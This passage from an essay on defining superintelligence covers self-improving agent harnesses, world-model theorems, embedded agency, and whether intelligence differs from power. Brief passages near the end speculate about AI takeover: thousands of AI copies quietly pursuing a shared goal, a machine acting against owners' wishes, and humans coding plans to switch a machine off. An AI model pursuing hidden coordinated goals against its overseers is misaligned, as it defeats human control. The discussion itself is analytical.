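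| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Polyglot, small sample | 50.8% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot, small sample | 50.8% | 93.2% |

On 60 tasks, the difference between 73.3% and 78.3% is only three tasks, and Liu and colleagues could do only a few repeated runs. The Polyglot results are more impressive, but they also show why "improvement" needs a measure. When Liu and colleagues gave the agents that had evolved on Polyglot a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, the Huxley agent scored 13.3%, below the first agent's 16.7%, while the Mendel agent scored 26.7%.

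All three systems change only the harness, not the language model, which does most of the reasoning. The first agent in the 2026 experiments already scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than the Darwin Gödel Machine did after 80 rounds. The comparison is rough because the samples and starting agents differ, but it suggests that better models, trained in the usual way, contributed more than the rewriting did. Zhang and colleagues leave agents that rewrite their own training program to later work.

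The Darwin Gödel Machine also protects its search procedure, since no agent can change how the archive works. Other projects protect different parts. The agents in *Hyperagents* (2026) can also edit the procedure they use to propose and make further changes. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* describes Dream-RSI, which improves how it explores and leaves the coding agent unchanged. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

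The best evidence for recursion comes from a comparison by Zhang and colleagues. In one version of their system, the original agent wrote every change, so the part that made the improvements never got better. This version made progress early on, but its gains soon tapered off and the full system overtook it, so improving the improver helped. The experiment doesn't refute Drexler, because it had no third version in which other programs improved a separate development program. It therefore doesn't show that the improver and the thing it improves have to be the same system.

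If programs take over AI research task by task, as Drexler expects, the pace may rise slowly at first. Suppose an AI model takes over a quarter of a company's research and finishes that work instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. The research as a whole would go only about 1.33 times as fast. To double the pace, the model would have to do half of the work instantly.

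## How much of its environment an optimiser must understand

The proposed definition doesn't require a process to know anything about the world it acts in. This raises the separate questions of whether an optimiser needs any world model, whether having one amounts to understanding, and how much of the environment the model has to cover.

Many writers use "world model" for more than information that predicts the effects of an agent's actions. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers apply the term to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together.

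### An optimiser that predicts nothing

Natural selection is the clearest case of an optimiser without a model. Organisms vary, they pass on some of their differences, and some leave more descendants than others. This process has produced organs as complex as the eye, but nothing in it represents what a new variant will do, so each variant has to be tried in the environment. Definitions that equate intelligence with prediction therefore imply that natural selection has no intelligence, however good its designs are.

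Suppose an optimiser works on the panel of 20 switches by trial and selection. It starts with every switch off, flips one at random, and keeps the change only if the panel works better. If each switch helps on its own and i switches are still off, the chance of hitting one of them is i/20, so the next improvement takes 20/i flips on average. Summing over i from 1 to 20 gives about 72 flips. Someone who knows that "on" is better needs 20, while setting the whole panel at random takes about a million attempts. With a thousand switches, trial and selection takes about 7,500 flips and the informed person takes 1,000.

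Now suppose the panel does nothing until all 20 switches are on. The selective process undoes every flip, so it never turns them all on, whereas someone who knows the wiring still needs only 20 flips. Real populations also keep changes that make no difference, so they might reach the final state by luck, but selection can't guide them towards a benefit that arrives only at the end.

A world model is therefore not necessary for optimisation, even of very complex designs. A model makes optimisation faster, because an optimiser that has one can reject a bad design without building it. It also lets the optimiser accept a step that is useful only later. That is part of why Yudkowsky expects human engineers to do far better than natural selection in the same time. But evolution is also slow because each test takes a generation and many useful mutations vanish by chance before they can spread, so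 its slowness doesn't show exactly how much difference a model makes.

Genomes arguably contain a model of the environment, but natural selection doesn't use it when the next mutation occurs. A bird that flies south when the days shorten has, in effect, inherited a forecast of winter, but only the bird acts on that forecast.

### The good regulator theorem

Regulators, which hold some outcome steady in spite of disturbances, might seem to need a model more than natural selection does. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, claimed to prove that regulators need one if they are "maximally both successful and simple". Their corollary is that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate survival successfully and efficiently.

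In their setting, a system is in some state, the regulator chooses an action, and the two together determine an outcome. The regulator is successful if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible, which means that the outcome varies as little as possible. Take a room that is cold, mild or hot in the morning, and a regulator that can heat it, cool it or do nothing. The argument has two steps:

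1. Suppose that on cold mornings the regulator sometimes brings the room to 20 degrees and sometimes to 22. If it always chose whichever of these temperatures was more common overall, the outcome would vary less. A regulator with the lowest possible entropy therefore always produces the same outcome from the same state.
2. Two actions may produce the same outcome, such as turning on a gas heater or an electric one. Alternating between them does no harm but makes the regulator more complicated. The simplest regulator always uses the same one.

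The simplest successful regulator therefore always takes the same action in a given state of the system. Conant and Ashby count this mapping from states to actions as a model of the system.

This result is much weaker than the title suggests. The theorem doesn't apply to the regulator that alternates between the heaters, even though that regulator is as good as any other. More seriously, a mapping from states to actions need not contain any information about the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it could assign the same action to every state. If a vent brings the room to 15 degrees whatever the morning was like, the simplest successful regulator opens the vent every day without measuring the temperature. It would also count as successful if the vent brought the room to −15 degrees, because success here means low entropy, which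 only requires a steady outcome.

Even a mapping that varies with the state, such as the delivery robot's table of sixty entries, specifies which action to take without predicting what would happen if the robot did something else. Zhuravlev (2026), in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers*, notes that the theorem also assumes the regulator knows the state of the system perfectly, which no robot with a camera does.

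### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

Researchers in artificial life have built many machines that do their tasks with no apparent internal model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that also covers these machines by redefining "having a model".

The agent in Virgo and colleagues' model has an internal state that determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if the good combinations include a set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues call this a regulating set.

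The thermostat from earlier, which turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, is a simple example. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step with the heating on and cools by one degree with it off, and temperatures from 18 to 22 count as good. If the heating is on at 18, the room warms to 22, the heating goes off, the room cools to 18, and the cycle repeats. The regulating set consists of "on" with 18 to 21 degrees and "off" with 19 to 22. The starting point matters because a room that starts at 22 with the heating on warms to 23, which is outside the good range.

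An observer can now describe the thermostat as if it had beliefs. When the heating is on, it "believes" that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees, and when the heating is off, between 19 and 22. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. If the room is between 18 and 21 and the heating is on, the next temperature must be between 19 and 22. If the thermostat then reads above 21, the temperature must be 22. The thermostat switches off, and its belief becomes "between 19 and 22", which is correct but vaguer than it could be. Virgo and colleagues permit this because they allow an agent to forget.

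An agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can ascribe to it beliefs that update consistently and according to which its goal is always met. This theorem needs no further assumptions about the regulator, so it also covers agents that see only part of their environment.

However, the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state. Under the theorem, we can ascribe to it a permanent belief that the door is in one of the right positions, but this doesn't show that the doorstop thinks. A detective's beliefs about a case, by contrast, change with every clue and determine where the detective looks next. Conant and Ashby inferred that designers might as well start by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues reject this conclusion because a regulator can succeed with a trivial one.

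The beliefs also depend partly on the observer, who decides what the agent is, what it is trying to do and which regulating set to use. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat's sensor, the thermostat stays off while the room gets colder. The belief that the room is between 19 and 22 degrees is then false, though nothing inside the thermostat is broken.

On this account, every successful regulator has a world model, but only because the standard for having one is so low. The more important question for a definition of superintelligence is how much true information about the environment a capable agent must contain.

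### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent must contain a great deal of information about its environment if it can achieve many different goals. They assume the environment has a finite number of states and the agent can always see which one it is in. For each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states are fixed. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. Without a ramp out of the cellar, the delivery robot would be stuck there, so its building would not meet this condition.

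We can give the agent any goal made up of subgoals, such as "fetch the parcel, then press the lift button, then reach the office". The number of subgoals in a row is the depth of the goal, n. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot may either repair a machine or find an engineer. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

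P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it).

The failure rate, δ, lies between 0 and 1. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, our robot must succeed at least 60% of the time. The bound has to hold for every goal up to depth n, though the proof uses only a small selection of them.

To see how an agent's choices reveal its environment, suppose that pressing the lift button opens the door 70% of the time. We tell the robot to press the button ten times. It succeeds if it beeps first and the door then opens at most k times, or if it flashes its light first and the door then opens more than k times. Its first action shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

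| k | Chance of success after beeping | Chance of success after flashing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

With 10 presses, a perfect robot flashes its light for every k up to 6 and beeps from 7 onwards. Richens and colleagues estimate the probability by subtracting one half from the switching point and dividing by the number of presses. This gives 0.65, while the true probability is 0.7. With 100 presses, the robot switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695.

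A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse option if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. In the table, this means it can choose either option when k is 6 or 7, but not when k is 5 or 8. It therefore switches at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. Even for a robot this unreliable, the estimate is within 0.15 of the true probability. An outsider can reconstruct the whole environment without looking inside the robot by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

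For any transition with true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each button press counts as two subgoals and the opening signal counts as one, so ten presses give a depth of 21. The next table shows the bound for an even chance and for a rare event.

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
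| 11 | 0.1 | 0.236 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.224 | 0.044 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must still contain a fairly accurate model if its goals are deep enough. The last column shows what the model may leave out. At depth 101, the possible error for an event with a probability of 1% is larger than 1%, so the agent may behave as if the event never happened. If the lift has a 1% chance of getting stuck on each trip, ignoring that risk is harmless for a few trips, but over 100 trips there is a 63% chance that the lift gets stuck at least once. Deeper goals therefore require the agent to know about rarer events.

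### The experiment and the exception

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities.

| Depth of the goals | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
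|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, yet the procedure still worked because they did well on average. Asking about goals deeper than 100 hardly helped. I suspect the remaining error was mostly the agents' own, because 10,000 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action give only about 100 observations of each. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03.

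The experiment is weaker evidence about how agents develop models. Richens and colleagues gave their agents an explicit model to plan with, then recovered that model using a procedure that had no access to it. This tests the procedure, but not whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one anyway, so the argument for that rests on the theorem alone.

The theorem does not extend to agents concerned only with immediate outcomes. Suppose two lift buttons work equally well and a robot's only goal is for the door to open at the next step. Pressing either button is optimal, whether the door then opens 1% of the time or 99%. If one button is better, the robot has to know which, but not how good either is. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent can't be used to set any limits on the probabilities in its environment.

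This helps to explain how natural selection can work without understanding its environment. A variant spreads if it leaves more descendants now, and the process involves no planning over a sequence of future steps. The theorem is also about agents that pursue whatever goal we give them, which natural selection can't do. Nor does the theorem cover the robot with the sixty-entry table, because that robot has only one goal.

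Richens and colleagues argue that a general agent must have a world model. They are disagreeing with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations because the world is its own best model. If they are right, an agent that uses its options for many long-term goals already has a world model, so adding that requirement to the proposed definition would change little for such an agent. The requirement would, however, exclude some narrow or short-sighted optimisers.

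### Agents that toss coins or can't see

The proof assumes that the agent sees everything and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If a robot acts at random, for example by beeping 60% of the time and flashing its light 40% of the time, we have to look at which action it favours. This works only if its failure rate is below one half, because a robot that fails exactly half the time could toss a coin every time, and we would learn nothing about the lift from its actions.

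Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough. The alternatives might be "the lift fails on the next press" and "the lift works n times in a row". Suppose the lift fails 5% of the time. The probability that it works 58 times in a row is slightly more than 5%, and for 59 times it is slightly less. A perfect robot therefore bets on the run of successes when n is 58 and on the failure when n is 59. From that switch, we can infer that the failure probability is between 4.96% and 5.03%.

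The result for agents that can't see everything holds even if all states look the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. In the proof, the best agent makes an informed first choice and then moves at random until it has visited the right place often enough. It isn't penalised for taking a very long time, and Cifuentes suspects that adding such a penalty might make the result false. If the goals instead refer to what the agent observes, an agent that can't tell any states apart can be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind its observations.

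I think this limits the extension more than the title suggests. A robot that can't see must still bet correctly about the lift, so it must already have the probability. The theorem doesn't cover how the robot could have learned it through sensors that can't tell one state from another.

### A table that contains a map

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy contains information about its environment. They don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. For example, a perfect planner could expand the delivery robot's table from sixty entries for one goal to an entry for every combination of goal and possible history. An outsider could then recover a map of the building by querying the robot about the lift and the doors, even though the robot only looks up entries in its table.

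If someone moves a wall, a robot that plans from a map has to correct only one line, and its routes to every destination change accordingly. A robot that looks up its moves in a table now has thousands of wrong entries, and correcting one doesn't correct the others. In a modest sense, then, an agent understands part of its environment if a small piece of new information about that part corrects its choices for many goals at once. By this standard, only the robot with the map has any understanding, although the map and the table contain the same information.

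Researchers can look for a model of the environment in a neural network by finding the part that represents, say, the positions on a game board, changing it, and checking whether the network's moves change as if the board itself had changed. Richens and colleagues warn against treating success as proof that the network has a model, because an agent that responds correctly to such changes would already need a causal model, so the reasoning may be circular. This objection is weaker if we already know that the information is present and only want to know whether the network uses it.

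Coping with a changed environment also takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. Suppose a lamp beside the lift is lit whenever the motor has power. While the building stays the same, the robot needs to know only that the light and the power go together. If the bulb burns out, the robot also needs to know that the power lights the lamp and not the other way round. Otherwise it may conclude that the lift has no power.

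Someone who judges an agent by its choices can also underestimate how much it knows. The agent may have an excellent model of its environment but plan badly with it, like a person who knows every street in a city but chooses poor routes.

### What an observation is worth

To use a world model, an agent usually also needs to know what state the environment is in now. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) how much that knowledge can help. Their bound is

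ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Each ΔH is the amount by which a controller reduces a system's entropy, or the uncertainty about its state. ΔH_open is the most a controller can achieve without observing the system, and ΔH_closed is what it achieves when it observes the system before acting. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller C, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. According to *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, each bit of observation therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

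The simplest case is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, so there is one bit of uncertainty. The controller can flip the switch or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because the odds stay even whether or not it flips the switch. If it looks first, it can flip the switch only if the switch is off. The switch is then certain to be on, so one bit of observation has removed one bit of uncertainty.

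If the sensor is right only 90% of the time, an observation provides 0.53 bits. A controller that follows the sensor leaves the switch on 90% of the time, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The controller has again removed as many bits of uncertainty as it observed.

If the controller has a button that turns the switch on regardless of its current position, it can remove the whole bit of uncertainty without looking. A powerful enough action can make up for not knowing the present state, as the vent did for the room's regulator. This makes it harder to infer understanding from success, because a system may control its surroundings either by knowing a lot about them or by having tools that work without such knowledge.

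The bound covers only one round of observing and acting. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes analogous results for repeated rounds, though for physical entropy. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the result is good, since a controller that always turns the switch off removes the same one bit. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), later work extended the analysis to other measures of cost. The same paper develops its own version of the theory and applies it to reducing the drag of a turbulent flow along a wall.

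### An agent smaller than its world

Even if more knowledge never hurts and often helps, a superintelligence can't model everything, as Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Much of the theory of rational choice treats the agent as outside its environment and larger than it, able to store an exact copy of the environment and work out the consequences of every action. But a real agent is part of its environment. To model the environment in every detail, it would have to model itself in every detail, and that model alone would have to be as big as the whole agent.

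Suppose a robot has 1,000 bits of memory and the rest of the world is a single switch. The memory and the switch together have 2¹⁰⁰¹ possible states, but the memory alone has only 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The robot therefore can't have a different memory state for every state of the world, even if it uses its memory for nothing else.

A robot can still know a great deal about itself. A program can contain a complete copy of its own code, and a short set of rules may describe a very large world. But no agent can keep an up-to-date record of every detail. An agent that tries to predict itself can also run into contradictions. If a robot always does the opposite of what it predicts it will do, none of those predictions can be right.

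Demski and Garrabrant list several resulting problems. The true world may not be among the possibilities the agent considers. The agent may be uncertain about the consequences of what it knows because it hasn't had time to work them out. It needs models at several levels of detail, including coarse ones like a road map, which leaves out the atoms in the road. When it adopts a better model, its goal may refer to something the new model doesn't contain.

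AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, illustrates the first of these problems. It considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, but AIXI itself isn't computable even in this weak sense. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore doesn't consider worlds containing a second AIXI, so proofs that assume it considers the true world don't apply there. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) starts with the environment instead, treating it as a universal computer that runs the agent as one of its computations.

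Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that achieves deep enough goals must contain an accurate model of the transitions those goals involve. An agent whose memory has no room for such a model must therefore fail at some goals. They also argue that how well an agent can generalise depends on how well it can learn how the world works, and that some domains may be too complex or unpredictable to learn in advance. In those domains the agent must keep learning as it acts, which takes time however fast it thinks. This is close to Benthall's point that prediction eventually needs new data.

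### Which ignorance matters

Every superintelligence will therefore be ignorant of something. Fox's paperclip maker, in *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, doesn't understand cheesecake or why the comedian Benny Hill is funny. Its ignorance of cheesecake doesn't protect anyone, because no step in making paperclips or defeating people seems to require understanding cheesecake.

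A simple test of whether an optimiser needs a piece of knowledge is whether having it would change a choice. Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know whether the lift is working today. The lift takes 2 minutes if it works, which it does 70% of the time, and 10 minutes if someone has to restart it. A ramp always takes 5. The lift is faster on average, at 4.4 minutes, so the robot uses it. If the robot could find out beforehand, it would take the ramp on days when the lift wasn't working and average 2.9 minutes, saving 1.5 minutes per trip. If the ramp took 12 minutes, the robot would use the lift either way, so finding out would save no time.

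The same gap in an agent's model can thus be harmful or harmless, depending on what else the agent could do. When an agent gains options, facts it could safely ignore before may start to matter. The delivery robot doesn't need to know anything about the upper floor until it picks up the lift key.

People can also supply the understanding that a machine lacks. A commenter under Fox's essay describes a program that designs aircraft wings by optimising their performance in a built-in fluid simulator. The program has no model of airports, passengers or weather, and its wings fly only because the people who wrote the simulator knew how air behaves. It may be a superb optimiser, but its environment is the simulator. If it had to get its wings built against the factory owners' wishes, it would need a model of the owners too.

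Fox's two examples of harmless ignorance, cheesecake and comedy, aren't equally convincing. Cheesecake has little to do with beating people in a contest, but comedy depends on what people expect, what embarrasses them and when they will see through a pretence. A machine could perhaps predict all of this without understanding the joke, but one that couldn't predict it would be bad at deceiving people.

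Even a failure to understand cheesecake might matter, because opponents who knew that the machine couldn't make sense of recipes could use them as a code for planning how to switch it off.

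## Where the definition and ordinary judgement of intelligence disagree

A head of state may know less science than any physicist in the country and still have far more options. The proposed definition counts those options towards superintelligence, although few people would consider them a sign of intelligence. The table applies the definition's three conditions to three things that gain options without seeming especially intelligent, and to two machines that seem intelligent but gain no options.

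| Case | Optimises | Improves itself | Choices expand its options |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator | Yes | Yes, if practice counts or if "itself" includes the regime | Yes |
| A firm that reinvests its profits | Yes | Yes, if it improves its methods and doesn't just grow | Yes |
| A spreading virus | Only in a loose sense | Only as a lineage | It spreads, but makes no choices |
| A machine that only answers questions | Yes, among possible answers | No | No |
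| An agent that aims to leave no trace | Depends on the baseline | Not necessarily | No |

### A dictator, a bakery and a virus

Suppose ten government posts each have two candidates, and a dictator controls one of the appointments. He can choose between two outcomes, so his empowerment is 1 bit. If he gains control of all ten appointments, he can choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 governments. His empowerment rises to 10 bits, though his judgement of the candidates may be no better than before.

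The dictator also steers events towards outcomes he ranks higher, so only the self-improvement condition could exclude him. In the weak sense, he meets it as soon as practice makes him better at giving speeches or spotting rivals. The stricter, recursive sense would exclude him because nobody can do much to redesign how their own brain learns. But it would exclude Einstein too, so it rules out the dictator for a reason unrelated to his intelligence. If "itself" covers the whole regime, he may meet even the recursive version, because loyal officials can devise better ways to recruit loyal officials.

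A bakery that starts with one shop, reinvests its profits and grows by 10% a year has 117 shops after fifty years. If every shop works exactly like the first, the firm has more money and more options but no better methods, so a strict reading of "improves itself" excludes it. A bakery that also pays for better ovens, and for a department that gets better at finding better ovens, meets all three conditions, but a chain of bakeries is not a superintelligence. The firm may be intelligent because its staff are, but their intelligence doesn't depend on how many shops it has.

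Chen argues against defining intelligence as adaptation by citing tardigrades, jumping spiders and viruses that can infect several species. All of them adapt very well, but people credit them with little or no intelligence. The viruses are also a problem for the proposed definition if we read it loosely. A viral lineage improves, because natural selection favours variants that spread better, and each new host species gives it more places to spread.

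The words "goal-directed" and "choices" exclude the virus. A virus particle does not select its host, so it has no empowerment. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on a system to find out whether it contains a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have one. If a drug blocks the protein that a virus uses to enter cells, the particles carry on as before. A variant that enters another way may eventually appear and spread, but not because anything in the virus searched for one. By contrast, if a flood closes the road to the bakery's flour mill, the managers look for another mill that day, because their plans record how much bread they mean to sell.

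### Intelligence and power

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls being asked what intelligence is. He answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel considers all three competent and clever, but he concluded that he had defined intelligence as power, a definition that he says would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

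If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people do not stand out for it. Patel suspects that extreme power is less closely related to this skill than to height. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. Outside games, power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together.

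Patel expects intelligence to benefit mainly groups. He gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. He also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income but strongly with how well nations do. The comparison between nations is weaker evidence than it looks, because rich countries can pay for the schooling and nutrition that raise test scores. Patel likewise expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink everyone.

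Stalin is a weaker counterexample to Legg and Hutter's definition than to the proposed one. His record comes from one country and, for most of his career, from one position. Legg and Hutter's formula would score him across many different environments, where every other agent would start with the same possible actions as he did. His score would therefore reflect his political skill but not his control of the secret police. The proposed definition counts the options a process has actually gained, so it doesn't separate his skill from the power his position gave him.

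Stalin began without high office, so his rise shows some ability, but not necessarily great ability. Somebody was going to win the struggle to succeed Lenin, and whoever won would have looked like a master strategist afterwards, much as one of 5,000 people flipping coins to set the 20 switches will probably get 18 of them on.

A commenter under a repost of Patel's essay makes a different objection. People have different abilities, so a complex goal requires many people, and power goes to whoever is best placed to direct them. An AI could run as thousands of copies, nearly identical except for their immediate context, and these could pursue a shared goal in ways that people would find hard to prevent or even notice. The commenter adds that a machine with the right training data could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people.

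This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence brings little power, because the copies could do without the authority that a human leader needs. But they would still need computers, electricity and money, which people control at the start. Identical copies can also have different goals, as when one negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller. Copying is also a problem for the proposed definition, because a thousand copies can do a thousand things at once. Making them expands the system's options, even though no single copy has become more intelligent.

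### Hanson's question

Hanson raised a similar worry in 2008, when he asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power. One reader replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence. Someone who buys a phone, for instance, pays for the work of the engineers who designed it. But this doesn't explain the advantage of someone who inherits an oil field.

Yudkowsky's answer is to divide by the resources used, which would lower Stalin's score because he had the resources of an entire country. But if Patel is right, the most important resources are authority and trust, which have no units of measurement.

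Another reader imagined that the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein, without higher rank or greater strength, because he can take an action that Einstein would never think of. If the password has 12 characters, each a digit or one of 26 letters, typing it correctly amounts to 62 bits of optimisation relative to typing at random. Chollet's definition would discount this success because the idiot already had the answer.

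One proposal for separating intelligence from power compares what an agent achieves with the average result of all the options it had. By this measure, being unable to raise an arm doesn't make a paralysed person less intelligent, because raising it is not one of their options. We can also rank the options instead of averaging their results. Suppose a dictator gives the 250th best of 1,000 possible orders. That order is in the top quarter of his options, which scores 2 bits. A clerk who takes the best of eight possible actions scores 3 bits.

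This gives the dictator about the right score, but it has two weaknesses. The clerk could never score more than 3 bits, however brilliant, so having few options still lowers the maximum score. The score also depends on what we count as an option. A supporter of the proposal noted that if options are patterns of activity in the brain, paralysis caused by brain damage lowers the score, but paralysis caused by nerve damage does not.

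### Machines that gain no options

A hypothetical machine receives a question, prints an answer and then erases everything it worked out. It is given a 200-digit number that is the product of two 100-digit primes and asked for either prime. A randomly guessed 100-digit prime would have a chance of about 1 in 2^323, or 323 bits, of being correct. The machine prints a correct answer in a second. It does equally well on questions about proteins, bridges and tax law.

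Most people would call this question-answering machine extremely intelligent. It optimises, if we count possible answers as outcomes. But it doesn't improve itself, and after a million questions its only option is still to print an answer. The people who use it may gain many options, for example by building a better battery from one of its designs. We could include them in the system, but then the options expand because of their choices, not the machine's.

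A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay described a more extreme case, in which a vastly intelligent AI runs on a disk with a power supply and all kinds of sensors but has no way to affect anything. It can only think about what it would do. Under a definition based on results, it would not count as intelligent because it steers nothing.

A defender of the proposed definition could say that these machines would expand their options if someone gave them hands or an internet connection. The definition would then depend on what a process could do rather than what it does, which is probably better, but it would be harder to apply. A delivery robot would also expand its options if someone added a brilliant planner, so we would have to decide which additions leave the machine the same.

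The other kind of machine aims to leave the world as it was, which could mean keeping the world in its present condition or leaving it as it would have been without the machine. A museum guard robot that tries to keep every painting in its present condition has to prevent theft, fire and damp. It may have good reasons to acquire keys, money and influence, so it can meet the clause about options. A robot with the second aim has no such reasons, and would let the museum burn if the fire would have happened anyway.

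Causing as little disturbance as possible shows intelligence only in combination with another goal, because a brick causes no disturbance at all. Suppose two delivery robots run the same program, and each must deliver a parcel with as little disturbance as possible. Each route causes a disturbance between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. The slower robot can check nine routes before it sets off, and its best route causes a disturbance of 10 on average. The faster one can check 999, which reduces the average to 0.1, so it has less visible effect on the building. It also puts the lift key back on its hook, so it finishes with no more options than it started with.

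Optimisation power can also fail to detect skill at leaving no trace. If the baseline is the world without the agent, the default outcome is already perfect by that standard, so an agent that matches it exactly scores log₂(1) = 0 bits. The agent scores high only if the baseline is a robot that drives around at random and knocks over chairs.

### Steering energy

A definition published online in March 2026 describes intelligence as "adaptive control of energy through information" and is meant to cover plants, animals, institutions and machines. Under the longer version, a system is intelligent to the degree that it uses information and feedback to capture, store and direct resources towards its goals. It must also maintain itself or its goals, and preserve or expand its future options as conditions change.

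The definition concerns how well a system controls energy, not how much it uses. The author anticipates the objection that it equates intelligence with using a lot of energy. An exploding bomb releases far more energy than a mathematician needs for a week's work, but that does not make it more intelligent under the definition. A wildfire also channels a great deal of energy, but it does not adapt its use to any goal, and it burns up what it would need to continue. A beaver, by contrast, spends energy on a dam that gives it better access to food later.

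The "preserve or expand" definition fits the case of the robot in the flooded building better than the proposed definition does, because the robot loses options whatever it does but preserves as many as it can.

The author separates three things that people often call intelligence. Intrinsic intelligence is how good a system's model and control policy are. Effective intelligence is how much energy and how many resources it can steer. Autonomy is how far it can keep itself running without outside support. For example, giving a language model memory, tools and a budget may leave its intrinsic intelligence about the same while greatly increasing its effective intelligence.

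This split describes all five cases sensibly. The dictator has enormous effective intelligence and perhaps ordinary intrinsic intelligence. He is less autonomous than he looks, because his power would vanish if his officials stopped obeying him. Opening identical bakeries raises only the firm's effective intelligence. The virus has little intrinsic intelligence and cannot reproduce without a host's cells. The question-answering machine and the careful delivery robot have good control policies but little influence.

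However, the split doesn't tell us how to measure a control policy. If we give two agents the same resources and compare the results, which one does better can depend on how much we give them. Suppose manager A turns a budget of 10 into 15 and 1,000 into 1,100, while manager B turns 10 into 12 and 1,000 into 1,300. A does better with the small budget and B with the large one, so we can't say whose policy is better until we choose a budget or a way to average over budgets.

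The boundary between intrinsic and effective intelligence is also unclear. The author counts memory as something added from outside. But a model that can keep notes may solve problems it couldn't solve without them, and we would usually call a person who lost their memory less capable, not merely less influential.

The main difficulty for the proposed definition is whether options count towards effective or intrinsic intelligence. An agent's options depend heavily on its resources, so they belong mostly to effective intelligence. If superintelligence means effective intelligence, a dictator has a great deal of it. If it means intrinsic intelligence, an increase in options is only indirect evidence for it. Comparing how many options different policies would preserve from the same starting point removes the dictator's advantage, but it still penalises the agent in the hall whose goal gives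 it good reason to take the right-hand door.

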